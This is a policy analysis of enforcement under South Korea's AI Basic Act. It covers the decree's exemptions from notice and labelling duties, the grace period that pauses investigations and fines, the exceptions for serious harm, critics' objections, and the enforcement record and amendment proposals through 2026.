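### Fewer violations to investigate

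The decree also limits Article 40 indirectly, because the ministry needs a possible violation to investigate and the decree narrows what counts as one. Shin & Kim explain that operators can skip some or all of the notices and labels if the use of AI is obvious or if they use it only for internal business. A complaint about missing labels on a company's internal slides would therefore give the ministry no grounds to investigate.

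The November draft went further for high-impact AI. A company offering a service with such a system would count as having taken the required measures if the system's developer had taken them, or if the company had taken similar measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products. An investigator would then have to look at the developer's work, or at another ministry's rules, before finding fault with the service provider.

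Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, criticised this approach in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025), an opinion piece on the September draft. Min argued that the rule for service providers freed most businesses that use AI from significant responsibility, and noted that the ministry could have added new areas to the Act's list of high-impact AI but chose not to. Min's criticism of the law's reach is fair, but the rule for service providers has a practical justification. A small clinic that buys diagnostic software can't easily explain how the developer trained it.

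Other parts of the decree make an investigator's job easier. Operators of high-impact AI must keep records of their measures for five years, so the records should still exist if someone complains three years later. The final decree also kept the draft's rule requiring these operators to post the main points of their plans and the contact details of the people supervising the system. An official, a journalist or a competitor can check online whether a company has posted anything.

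### From a pause on fines to a pause on investigations

The grace period began as a proposal to suspend the Act's fines. *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision* (Choonsik Yoo, 2025) reported that Bae Kyung-hoon said at his confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025 that he supported revising the Act to suspend its fines before it took effect. Such an amendment would have bound the ministry. The ministry instead announced how it would enforce the law. This needed no vote in the National Assembly, and a later minister could reverse it without one.

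In September the ministry planned to suspend fines for at least a year, but it would still be able to investigate companies and issue corrective orders. For startups that feared the cost of responding to an investigation, fines were the smaller problem, because they could already avoid most of them by obeying a corrective order.

At the science committee's audit of the ministry on 29 October, Hwang Jeong-a of the Democratic Party asked for a grace period of about three years for ventures and startups, covering both investigations and fines. She also asked that they get time to correct violations before being fined. Bae replied, "We are considering whether to grant a grace period," according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. He said the government was considering a grace period of more than one year for fines.

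Two weeks later, in its press release on the draft decree, the ministry still promised a grace period only for fines, with the details undecided. By the time the Act took effect, the grace period also covered investigations. Shin & Kim say it covers corrective orders too, which makes sense because those orders depend on investigations.

The grace period is guaranteed for one year instead of the three Hwang proposed, and it isn't limited to startups. In September the ministry had said it might vary the period by industry and company size, but the guides published in 2026 describe one policy for all businesses. Large foreign companies therefore benefit from relief that Hwang had requested for small Korean ones. CCIA had preferred a one-year period because the decree and some 400 pages of guidelines would not be final until shortly before the Act took effect, a concern that applied to companies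 of any size.

Small companies needed time to prepare. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) cites a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey in which 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI startups did not feel ready to comply. Startups had an interest in saying so while the government was still deciding, but many probably were unready, because the final decree didn't exist yet.

### The exceptional cases

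During the grace period, the ministry will investigate only in very exceptional circumstances. Shin & Kim, citing two ministry press releases, give as examples serious social issues involving loss of life or human rights violations. The International Trade Administration gives the same two examples and says the exception also applies to fines.

These are only examples, so the ministry can decide that something else is serious enough. Loss of life is fairly clear, but "human rights violations" could cover a great deal, since many harms from AI involve privacy, equality or dignity. A loan-scoring system that rejected applicants because of their sex would plausibly qualify. It is less clear whether one rejected applicant would be enough or whether the ministry would wait for hundreds.

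Under the policy, officials will also generally check compliance only after serious harm has occurred, even though the duties for high-impact AI and very large models are meant to prevent harm. The Business Software Alliance wanted something close to this for very large models. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that, on the day the Act took effect, officials described its safety duties for the most powerful models as a world first. For at least a year, officials will rely mostly on what companies send them to learn whether the companies are meeting those duties.

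The duties themselves have applied since January 2026, as Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, notes in a column, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). He advises companies to use the grace period to list their AI systems and check whether each one is high-impact. For example, a tool that corrects typing errors in job applications differs from one that ranks the applicants. Having a manager make the final decision may not keep the ranking tool out of the high-impact category if the manager simply approves the ranking. A company that decides its system isn't high-impact should record why, Lee writes, because otherwise it can't prove that it checked.

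A company that ignores the duties in 2026 also runs some risk of a later fine. South Korea's general law on administrative fines lets agencies impose them for up to five years after a violation ends. In theory, the ministry could fine a company in 2028 for failing to give users advance notice in 2026. The company would have a good argument that it had relied on the ministry's promise, because Korean administrative law protects reasonable reliance. The risk is smaller for missing labels, because the ministry must issue an order before it can impose a fine.

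### The startup example again

The startup with eight employees that sells AI portraits without labels would fare differently depending on when its rival complained.

If the rival complains in December 2026, the grace period will almost certainly protect the startup from a demand for documents, an order or a fine. The startup is still breaking the law, and it could ask the ministry's help desk how to label the portraits properly.

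If the rival complains after the grace period ends, and the final decree keeps the draft's terms, the startup has to rely on the exceptions. The ministry could dismiss the complaint because the rival wants to hurt a competitor. But if the rival attaches five unlabelled portraits, officials have reason to suspect a violation and may prefer to act. They could make a few portraits in the app and decide that they don't need documents from the startup, which would save its staff some work. The startup would still have to add the labels if the ministry ordered it to.

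If customers used the app to make sexual images of their classmates, the ministry could treat this as a human rights violation and investigate the startup even during the grace period. It could still examine only the startup, not the customers.

### Criticism of the relief

Min wrote that suspending fines "removes the immediate threat of punishment", and quoted ministry documents describing an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". This slightly overstated the policy in September 2025, when the ministry still planned to investigate companies and issue orders. Min also called the grace period "multi-year", although the ministry had promised only a minimum of one year. The criticism fits the policy of January 2026 better, because companies that cause no serious harm now have little to fear from the ministry.

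Seungmin Helen Lee, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, likewise argues that the grace period removes the consequences of breaking the law. She reports that South Korea's human rights commission warned of gaps and loopholes because the decree was unclear. Her example of weak protection is Grok, the chatbot from the US company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Lee says the Act would only require a watermark and fine xAI for leaving it out. This overstates the Act's force, since a missing label leads first to an order rather than a fine.

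In September, the ministry had defended the pause on fines by saying the law was not "intended to punish" but was a guide to help the industry adapt. It also offered consulting and financial support, especially for small companies. This is a reasonable response to startups that don't know what a valid label looks like, but it does little for people harmed by AI.

It also doesn't explain why the pause should cover companies that understand their duties and ignore them. The ministry could have kept investigating deliberate or repeated violations while giving everyone else time to adapt. Lee proposes phasing in enforcement, as the European Union does, and raising the fines instead of extending the grace period. Phasing would suit the Korean Act fairly well, because companies need less time to learn to label a picture than to build a risk management system for medical AI.

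### Enforcement in 2026

Published accounts of the Act's first ten months describe enquiries, industry complaints and proposed amendments, but no investigation under Article 40. The ministry could have opened one quietly, but a case serious enough to qualify as an exception would probably have made the news, so the power has most likely gone unused.

Most of the recorded activity has been at the help desk, which the Korea Software Industry Association runs for the ministry. 조 reports that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 117 of them about whether a system was high-impact. The total averages under 60 a month, which is modest for a law that covers every company offering AI products in the country. The desk's free advice is not an official ruling on whether a company's AI is high-impact.

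Some of the confusion comes from the ministry's own guidelines. A company may use an invisible, machine-readable watermark if it also tells users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. An unnamed legal expert told 조 that the Act itself doesn't distinguish visible from invisible marks. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants binding law rather than a ministry notice to define the "serious impact" that makes AI high-impact. If such questions are still open when investigations begin, companies will be disputing what the rules mean while officials request their records.

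One of the summer's amendment bills, proposed by Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party, would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact list, according to 안. This would extend Article 40 without changing its text, because the ministry could then investigate whether companies selling such systems had taken the required safety measures. The government also amended the decree from 21 July 2026, but the main changes Shin & Kim describe concern groups with poor access to AI and public purchasing of AI products.

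Businesses kept seeking changes to the Act. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 and objected that AI used only within a company faced the same rules as services for customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). The decree already exempts internal use from notices and labels, so this objection is probably more about high-impact AI, such as software for assessing staff.

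ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reported criticism from lawyers in November that the Act left unclear who had which duties, and lacked procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system that acts on its own causes an accident. Such an accident is among the more likely reasons for an investigation during the grace period, and officials would first have to work out which company to investigate.

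The ministry has opened a forum where industry, academics and civic groups can discuss changes to the Act, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. Public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no decision on whether to extend the grace period. Because the promise was for "at least" one year, the period can't end before 22 January 2027, and the ministry can extend it without the Assembly's approval.
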